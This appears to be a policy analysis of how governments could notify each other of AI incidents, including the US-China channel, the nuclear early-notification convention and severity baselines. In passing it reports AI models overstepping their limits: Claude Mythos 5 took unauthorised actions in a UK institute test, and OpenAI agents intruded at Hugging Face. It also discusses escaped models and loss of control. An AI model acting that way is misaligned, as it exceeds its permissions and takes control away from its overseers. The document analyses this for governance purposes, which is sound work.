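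The team uses the school shooting in Canada in February 2026 as its example of the harm that waiting can do. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The example fits the framework poorly, since the team's own criteria exclude it. The attacker's use of ChatGPT might have given warning of the attack, but the team did not treat ChatGPT as a cause.

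Gomez and colleagues are right about the main point of California's SB 53 but wrong on some details. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. In one passage they say that property damage also counts, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, which has its own definition. The duty to report is therefore narrower than they suggest, which strengthens their argument.

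They also write that a single death falls far below the law's minimums. That is true of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, but they note elsewhere that a single injury is enough when it results from stolen weights or loss of control. The law lets California's officials pass reports to the federal government but does not mention other countries.

### Small harms that add up

A second fault is to judge each incident separately. In late December 2025, people on X increasingly asked Grok to alter photographs of others so that they appeared undressed. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day. The other five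 leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

Gomez and colleagues call 6,700 the peak rate, but it is one researcher's average for one day, and such a count can't show whether each person had consented. Even if the true rate of non-consensual images were half that, it would still be far above the rate on the other sites.

A single altered photograph can badly hurt the person in it, but Gomez and colleagues think it might score only level 2 or 3. An authority that assessed each complaint separately could close every case without escalating any. Gate 4 would instead combine the images, because they came from the same system and kind of request. Fortune (2026) reported that many victims said their reports to X went unanswered.

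Other countries learned of the Grok images without any escalation scheme, because the images were public. Regulators opened investigations in 12 jurisdictions. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X first limited image editing to paying users, then blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok was still operating in the US with limited government intervention. The case is therefore good evidence for counting small harms together, but weaker evidence that earlier notice would have changed the response.

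Combining incidents is harder when they are spread over time or across companies. Investigators linked parts of the Russian influence campaign only months or years after the events, when the 30-, 60- and 90-day windows might have closed, and the criteria include no way to reopen a window. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the pattern. Even full data-sharing between AI developers would not have revealed it, because three of the campaign's four recorded incidents produced no meaningful signal in any developer's systems.

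### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Reporting rules use legal terms that engineers can't test during an emergency. Under the EU AI Act, for example, one kind of serious incident is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. To set up an alert for this, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one, and find a sign of the breach in its own data.

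Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. Suppose employers in several countries use the same recruitment software. Regulators could require a report whenever the software shortlists women at less than 80% of the rate for men for a month. If it shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women over that month, the ratio is 70%, and the supplier must report it before anyone decides whether the law was broken. The substitute would be imperfect because men's and women's qualifications might differ and because it would miss discrimination by age or race.

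The framework has the same problem at gate 5. Its severity scale, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, measures tangible outcomes and has no good way to score distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. This is why the Grok images stayed at level 3 even when the team combined them. The scale also makes no adjustment for children, although the research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered involved minors. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity test is "essentially non-functional" for psychological harm and large-scale manipulation. Ratings vary for other harms too. In work on the MIT repository, language models and people disagreed on 20% of severity ratings.

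### Harm with no beginning or end

The remaining fault is treating continuing harm as an event. A continuing harm, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, has no start date and affects people in many countries every day. Gate 6 would therefore escalate it permanently, and authorities would learn nothing from that. If they ignored it instead, they could miss a sharp rise in the harm.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, so that an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution triggers the report.

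Suppose developers and governments agree on what counts as a conversation that worsens a user's delusions. Each week, a provider checks a random sample of 100,000 conversations, with a baseline of 100 cases (0.1%). The provider must escalate if it finds more than 130 cases in one week or more than 460 over four weeks. If the underlying rate stays the same and cases are independent, the weekly count would exceed its limit by chance about once in 11 years. Now suppose the provider deploys a new model at the start of week 5.

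| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 104 | 95 | 109 | 98 | 116 | 124 | 119 | 127 |
| Four-week total | – | – | – | 406 | 418 | 447 | 457 | 486 |

No weekly count passes 130, but the four-week total passes 460 in week 8, so the provider escalates. The rate has risen only from about 0.10% to 0.12%, but for a provider with 100 million conversations a week, that means roughly 20,000 more harmful ones each week.

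If people use the system more, total harm can grow even when the rate doesn't, so governments may also want a limit on the total. The baseline must also stay fixed. If the provider reset it every year, the rate could grow by 10% a year without ever exceeding the four-week limit, which allows a rise of 15%.

Agreeing on a baseline can also look like accepting the harm. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, call for "acceptable baselines" for non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm. No level of sexual images of children is acceptable, so a baseline for them could only set the point at which a national case becomes an international one. Every image would still need a response in the country where the case arose.

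Developers need common definitions and continuous measurements before anyone can set tolerances. The estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have published count different things and are only snapshots, so a government could not use them to tell whether either company's product had got worse since last month.

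## International channels and plans for a joint response

An official who wants to tell another country about an incident needs a contact there, and both governments need a plan for what to do next. Governments can bind themselves to different degrees. They can describe incidents in a common format, exchange information voluntarily, or accept a duty to notify each other of certain events or to act together.

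| Level of agreement | What a government takes on | Where AI stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common report formats | Recording incidents or safety practices in the same terms | The OECD's incident framework and the G7's Hiroshima framework, both voluntary |
| Exchange of information | Meeting, and sharing what it chooses to share | The network of AI safety and security institutes, two new UN bodies and the planned US-China channel |
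| Duty to notify | Telling others whenever a defined event happens | EU rules for the EU's own members, with no worldwide equivalent |
| Duty to act together | Taking agreed steps after a notice | No known agreement |

The EU has gone furthest in setting up an international channel. Article 73 of its AI Act, which sets companies' deadlines for reporting serious incidents, also requires national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately of any they learn about. They will have little to report until the rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The article doesn't require them to notify governments outside the EU, such as those of the United States, China or Australia.

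### Describing incidents in the same terms

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (February 2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the industry, the data, the model and the task it was doing. A country can adopt the format and keep its own laws on who must report and when.

A common format makes it easier to match records. Australia might file the breach of its Medicare portal as a loss of government data, while a US agency files the same event as a fault in the way OpenAI tested a model. If both records list the date, the system and the type of harm in the same fields, a program can recognise them as one incident. But Australia would not have learned of the breach any sooner with a common format, because OpenAI could have submitted the form as late as it sent its email.

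The G7's Hiroshima framework covers companies' safety practices rather than individual incidents. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire on how they follow the code, including how they find risks, protect their models and manage incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can learn from the answers whether a company says it has an incident plan, but not whether the plan works or whether the company has recently needed it.

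### The institutes' network

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU's AI Office held the first meeting of an international network, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is a fair description of their joint work.

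In 2025, members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability. They also looked at how testers' choices, such as the temperature setting or the number of attempts allowed, changed the scores. So if one institute warns another that a model can break into a certain kind of server, the second needs to know what counted as success and how many attempts the model took.

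An institute can also discover an incident itself, as the UK's institute did when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. But members have no duty to tell each other about incidents, and China, which makes some of the world's most capable models, is not a member.

### The US-China channel

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the National Security Council and the State Department led the US side in Geneva, and that the channel did not continue after the change of US administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two governments then went more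 than two years without official talks on AI.

Talks resumed through a different part of each government. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations.

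Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the agreements. The Chinese account appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The US account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

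| | Chinese text | US text |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | The same, for "SI incidents" |

"AI" and "SI" probably mean the same thing here, since President Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The larger gap is that the two governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither text defines an incident or requires either side to report one. The channel should therefore be classed as an exchange of information. Even if it were working, a government that did not report an escaped model would not have broken the published agreement.

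Commentators in both countries noted that many details were missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public document specifies the threshold for an alert, who would handle it or what either side should do afterwards. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The questions the commentary lists are which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government doesn't comply.

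### What happened in November

A week before the US and Chinese leaders met again, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. On his return, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, gives his account at some length but does not mention the incident channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export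 controls unresolved.

The promised dialogue took place if "the next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times thought it apparently did. If the phrase meant a separate session between officials, there was no public sign of one by early December. Five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November, though the caption may have been out of date. Neither government had published a trigger, a contact point or a response time, though officials may have settled some of these in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

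### Designing a line that somebody answers

Existing lines between the US and China have often failed when needed. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok note. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both countries had the equipment, but they lacked an official willing or authorised to answer before the leadership had settled its position.

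Two proposals recommend routine contact between the United States and China. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends frequent non-emergency messages, so that the staff know each other and the procedure before a crisis. American and Soviet operators similarly sent hourly test messages over the Washington-Moscow hotline.

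The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. They have lasted for more than 25 years, but China suspended them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A dialogue on AI modelled on them could stop for just as long over a dispute unrelated to AI. It would be sensible to add a technical contact point that keeps running while the political meetings are suspended, if both sides would accept it.

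The proposals also differ from the Chinese commentary on whether the channel should be binding. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, because neither government is likely to join if it might lose an advantage. Yuyuan Tantian wants constraints, including some response to a failure to notify. A voluntary channel is much easier to set up, but a government would use it mainly when notice served its own interests. That includes some important cases. For example, a government whose model has malfunctioned inside a foreign power grid has a strong reason to explain that this isn't an attack. A government has much less reason to report that one of its developers has lost a copy of a dangerous model if nobody abroad has noticed.

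### Bringing in other countries

A warning channel between two governments doesn't reach the other 190 or so. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. A 40-member scientific panel summarises research on AI's risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies exchange information, but neither is responsible for receiving urgent reports, and the resolution that created them doesn't require governments to disclose incidents.

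Britain has proposed something closer to a notification scheme. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the plan under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It is still a proposal, and no other country has taken on a duty under it.

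The G20's advantage is that it includes both the US and China, but it works by consensus, so either can weaken the text. At the summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US has already agreed in principle to exchange notices with China, so it might still support a disclosure compact that covered only notices between governments and left regulation to each country.

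### The nuclear precedent

The best-known model for a duty to notify is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted on 26 September 1986 in response to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor had exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government told the world only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactivity from it.

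A country has to give notice when three conditions hold:

1. The accident involves one of the facilities or activities on a list, which includes reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. The operator can be a private company, as long as it is under the country's jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed a border, or may cross one, and could matter for the radiological safety of another state.

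The country must then "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be physically affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It can notify those states directly or through the agency, which passes the notification to other members and supplies details to any that ask. Every member names a contact point, and the agency's own contact point is available day and night.

Two features of this rule would suit AI well. A country must report what is likely to happen as well as what has happened, so it can't wait for confirmed harm. The duty to report also depends on the danger to other countries, so a similar rule would have covered the Medicare breach, provided the US government knew about it.

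The convention also specifies what a notice must contain. Most of the items have a counterpart in software, but they are harder to supply.

| Nuclear notice | Possible AI counterpart | Why it is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time, exact location and facility | When the activity began, the model's version and its operator | An agent can run in several countries at once, and nobody may know whose it is |
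| Established or assumed cause | A fault, a theft, misuse or an attack | The developer holds the logs |
| Amount and type of material released | Copies of the model, stolen passwords, systems entered | Copying leaves the original in place, and nobody can count the copies |
| Weather, to forecast the spread | Which organisations run the same model or the same vulnerable software | Companies keep their customer lists private |
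| Protective measures, taken or planned | Accounts blocked, access withdrawn, an earlier version restored | The details may help an attacker |

The analogy with nuclear accidents is weakest on detection. Any country can measure radiation, so a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to find it, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. Software has no comparable physical signature, and a hospital can detect an intruder in its network without being able to tell that it is an AI agent, let alone which company's. A country could therefore hide an AI incident with less risk of being caught, and a notification rule would have to rely more on inspections or penalties. The nuclear convention has neither, and leaves disputes to negotiation and, for members that accept this, arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

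Wind carries nuclear fallout to some countries before others, so the sender knows whom to call first, whereas a faulty update to a popular AI model also crosses borders but reaches every customer at about the same time. The states that "may be affected" could then be every state in the world, and a rule copied from the convention would produce either very few notices or a very large number.

Even the nuclear treaty does not require countries to report the most sensitive accidents, those involving nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI would probably exempt military systems too, although those are the ones whose malfunctions another country is most likely to mistake for an attack.

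### What to do once the notice arrives

A duty to act is much rarer than a duty to inform. A companion to the nuclear convention, adopted the same day, covers assistance after an accident. A country asked for help must promptly decide and announce whether it can provide any, but it doesn't have to help. Governments went no further than this for reactors even after Chernobyl, so a binding duty to act together on AI is unlikely to come soon. A more realistic aim is for each country to prepare compatible plans in advance.

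RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) considers what such a plan would need if people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. It divides the response into detection, escalation and then containment, and calls for a shared definition of loss of control, agreed warning signs, and clear lines of communication between developers and governments. The order is important because two countries that disagree on whether a model has escaped will not agree to isolate the data centre it is running in.

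China has a general emergency system with four phases, covering prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending this system to advanced AI, and notes that the prevention and warning phases still lack concrete mechanisms. It suggests using the kind of safety policy that OpenAI and several other developers have adopted for these phases, which ties stricter safeguards to capability thresholds.

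RAND's paper mostly deals with an emergency that has begun, while the paper on China mostly deals with preventing one and noticing it early. The two are compatible, and their common ground could be useful for the US-China channel. If developers in both countries tested for the same abilities, both sides would understand a message that a model had passed a given level before anything went wrong. No government has used either paper's arrangements in a real loss of control, so neither paper is evidence that they would work.

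Suppose the faulty update from the online shop's supplier has reached hospitals in 30 countries, and agents running on it have begun to enter other organisations' computers. The developer can restore the earlier version on its own servers. Governments can warn hospitals and banks, ask hosting companies to suspend copies the developer doesn't control, isolate affected public networks, preserve evidence and announce that the event is a malfunction. Some of these steps can interfere with each other. If one country shuts down the servers the agents are using, another may lose the chance to trace them. A joint plan could settle the order of these steps in advance and name an official in each country with the authority to act at night.

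Chatham House, the London research institute, argues for drafting international agreements before a crisis, so that governments have a text ready when they have the political will to act. The response to Chernobyl in 1986 supports this. Five months is very fast for a treaty, but the negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already published, on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Governments had largely left these guidelines unused until Chernobyl gave them a reason to turn them into law.

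Governments took much longer to reach agreement after Covid-19. They began negotiating a pandemic agreement in early 2022 and adopted it only in May 2025, with the part on sharing virus samples and vaccines still unfinished. The talks took more than three years, compared with five months for the earlier treaty, and they involved money and medicines, which are harder to agree on than notices. This suggests that drafts on AI should begin with notification, and that the costly promises about joint action need the most work before a crisis. Governments can also prepare for the wrong emergency, so they would have to test a draft in exercises and revise it.

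### Secrecy and mistrust

Center for American Progress (2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments need a serious conversation about losing control of advanced models, while accepting that their rivalry might make this look futile. US accusations illustrate the mistrust. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China denied this. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

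Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't need strategic trust. He said it rests on the recognition that both sides are vulnerable, and that agreed contacts and procedures could help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. This argument is persuasive for accidents that threaten both countries, but less so when a notice would embarrass the sender. A government that admits a model has escaped gives its rival an argument for sanctions, and the rival may suspect that the message is a cover story.

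Secrecy raises a similar problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. A government could safely warn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a common program. But if an unreleased model has escaped by a method nobody has seen before, the useful part of the warning is the method, which the sender wants to keep secret. The sender could instead describe what a victim would see, such as the pattern of traffic, so that the receiver could look for intruders without learning the method.

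### Whose agent was it?

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes limiting the channel to dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, theft and misuse by criminals. Clearly hostile acts by a state would be handled elsewhere. This limit makes political sense because neither government will use a safety line to admit spying. But the cause of an incident is often unknown when the call has to be made, so a government may not know whether the channel covers it.

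In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reports, that if the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there would have had four days to treat the intrusion as an American attack. Without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

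The channel would work better if either side could send a message before anyone knew the cause. The Chinese ministry could ask whether the US recognised the traffic, and the US could reply that it was checking with its developers, without either side assigning blame. A government could still issue a false denial, or make an honest mistake because its own companies had not told it anything. Better ways of tracing agents to their operators would reduce honest mistakes more than false denials.

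### Governments can pass on only what they know

Lim and Kok identify the absence of private companies as a key gap in the plan, and the 2026 incidents suggest it may be the largest. The United States and Australia are allies with many ways to contact each other, but Australia waited for news of the Medicare breach because OpenAI had the evidence and was slow to share it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the self-spreading program that infects 10 organisations on its first day and doubles daily. Suppose the developer needs five days to notice and tell its government, officials need two days to decide and pass the message on, and the receiving country needs one day to warn its hospitals.

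| | Total delay | Infected organisations when the warning goes out |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 days | 2,560 |
| A perfect hotline removes the officials' two days | 6 days | 640 |
| The developer takes one day instead of five | 4 days | 160 |
| Both | 2 days | 40 |

The hotline is worth having, but in this example faster reporting by the company would shorten the delay more. Although the example's numbers are invented, in the real cases the company often accounted for weeks of the delay.

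Governments can use their own laws to require companies to report incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, China gives most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an escaped agent. If both governments joined an international channel now, the US might learn of incidents at its own companies later than China would learn of incidents at Chinese companies. However, the Chinese rules concern network security and may not cover a model that misbehaves without breaching a network.

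Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could act before the federal government and build trust with China on a small scale. But California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their reporting threshold, so the state would have had no mandatory report to share.

Companies could also contact the affected organisation directly, without waiting for two governments to confer. A published list of emergency contacts, like the one the nuclear convention requires, would cost very little and would not require agreement on what counts as an incident.
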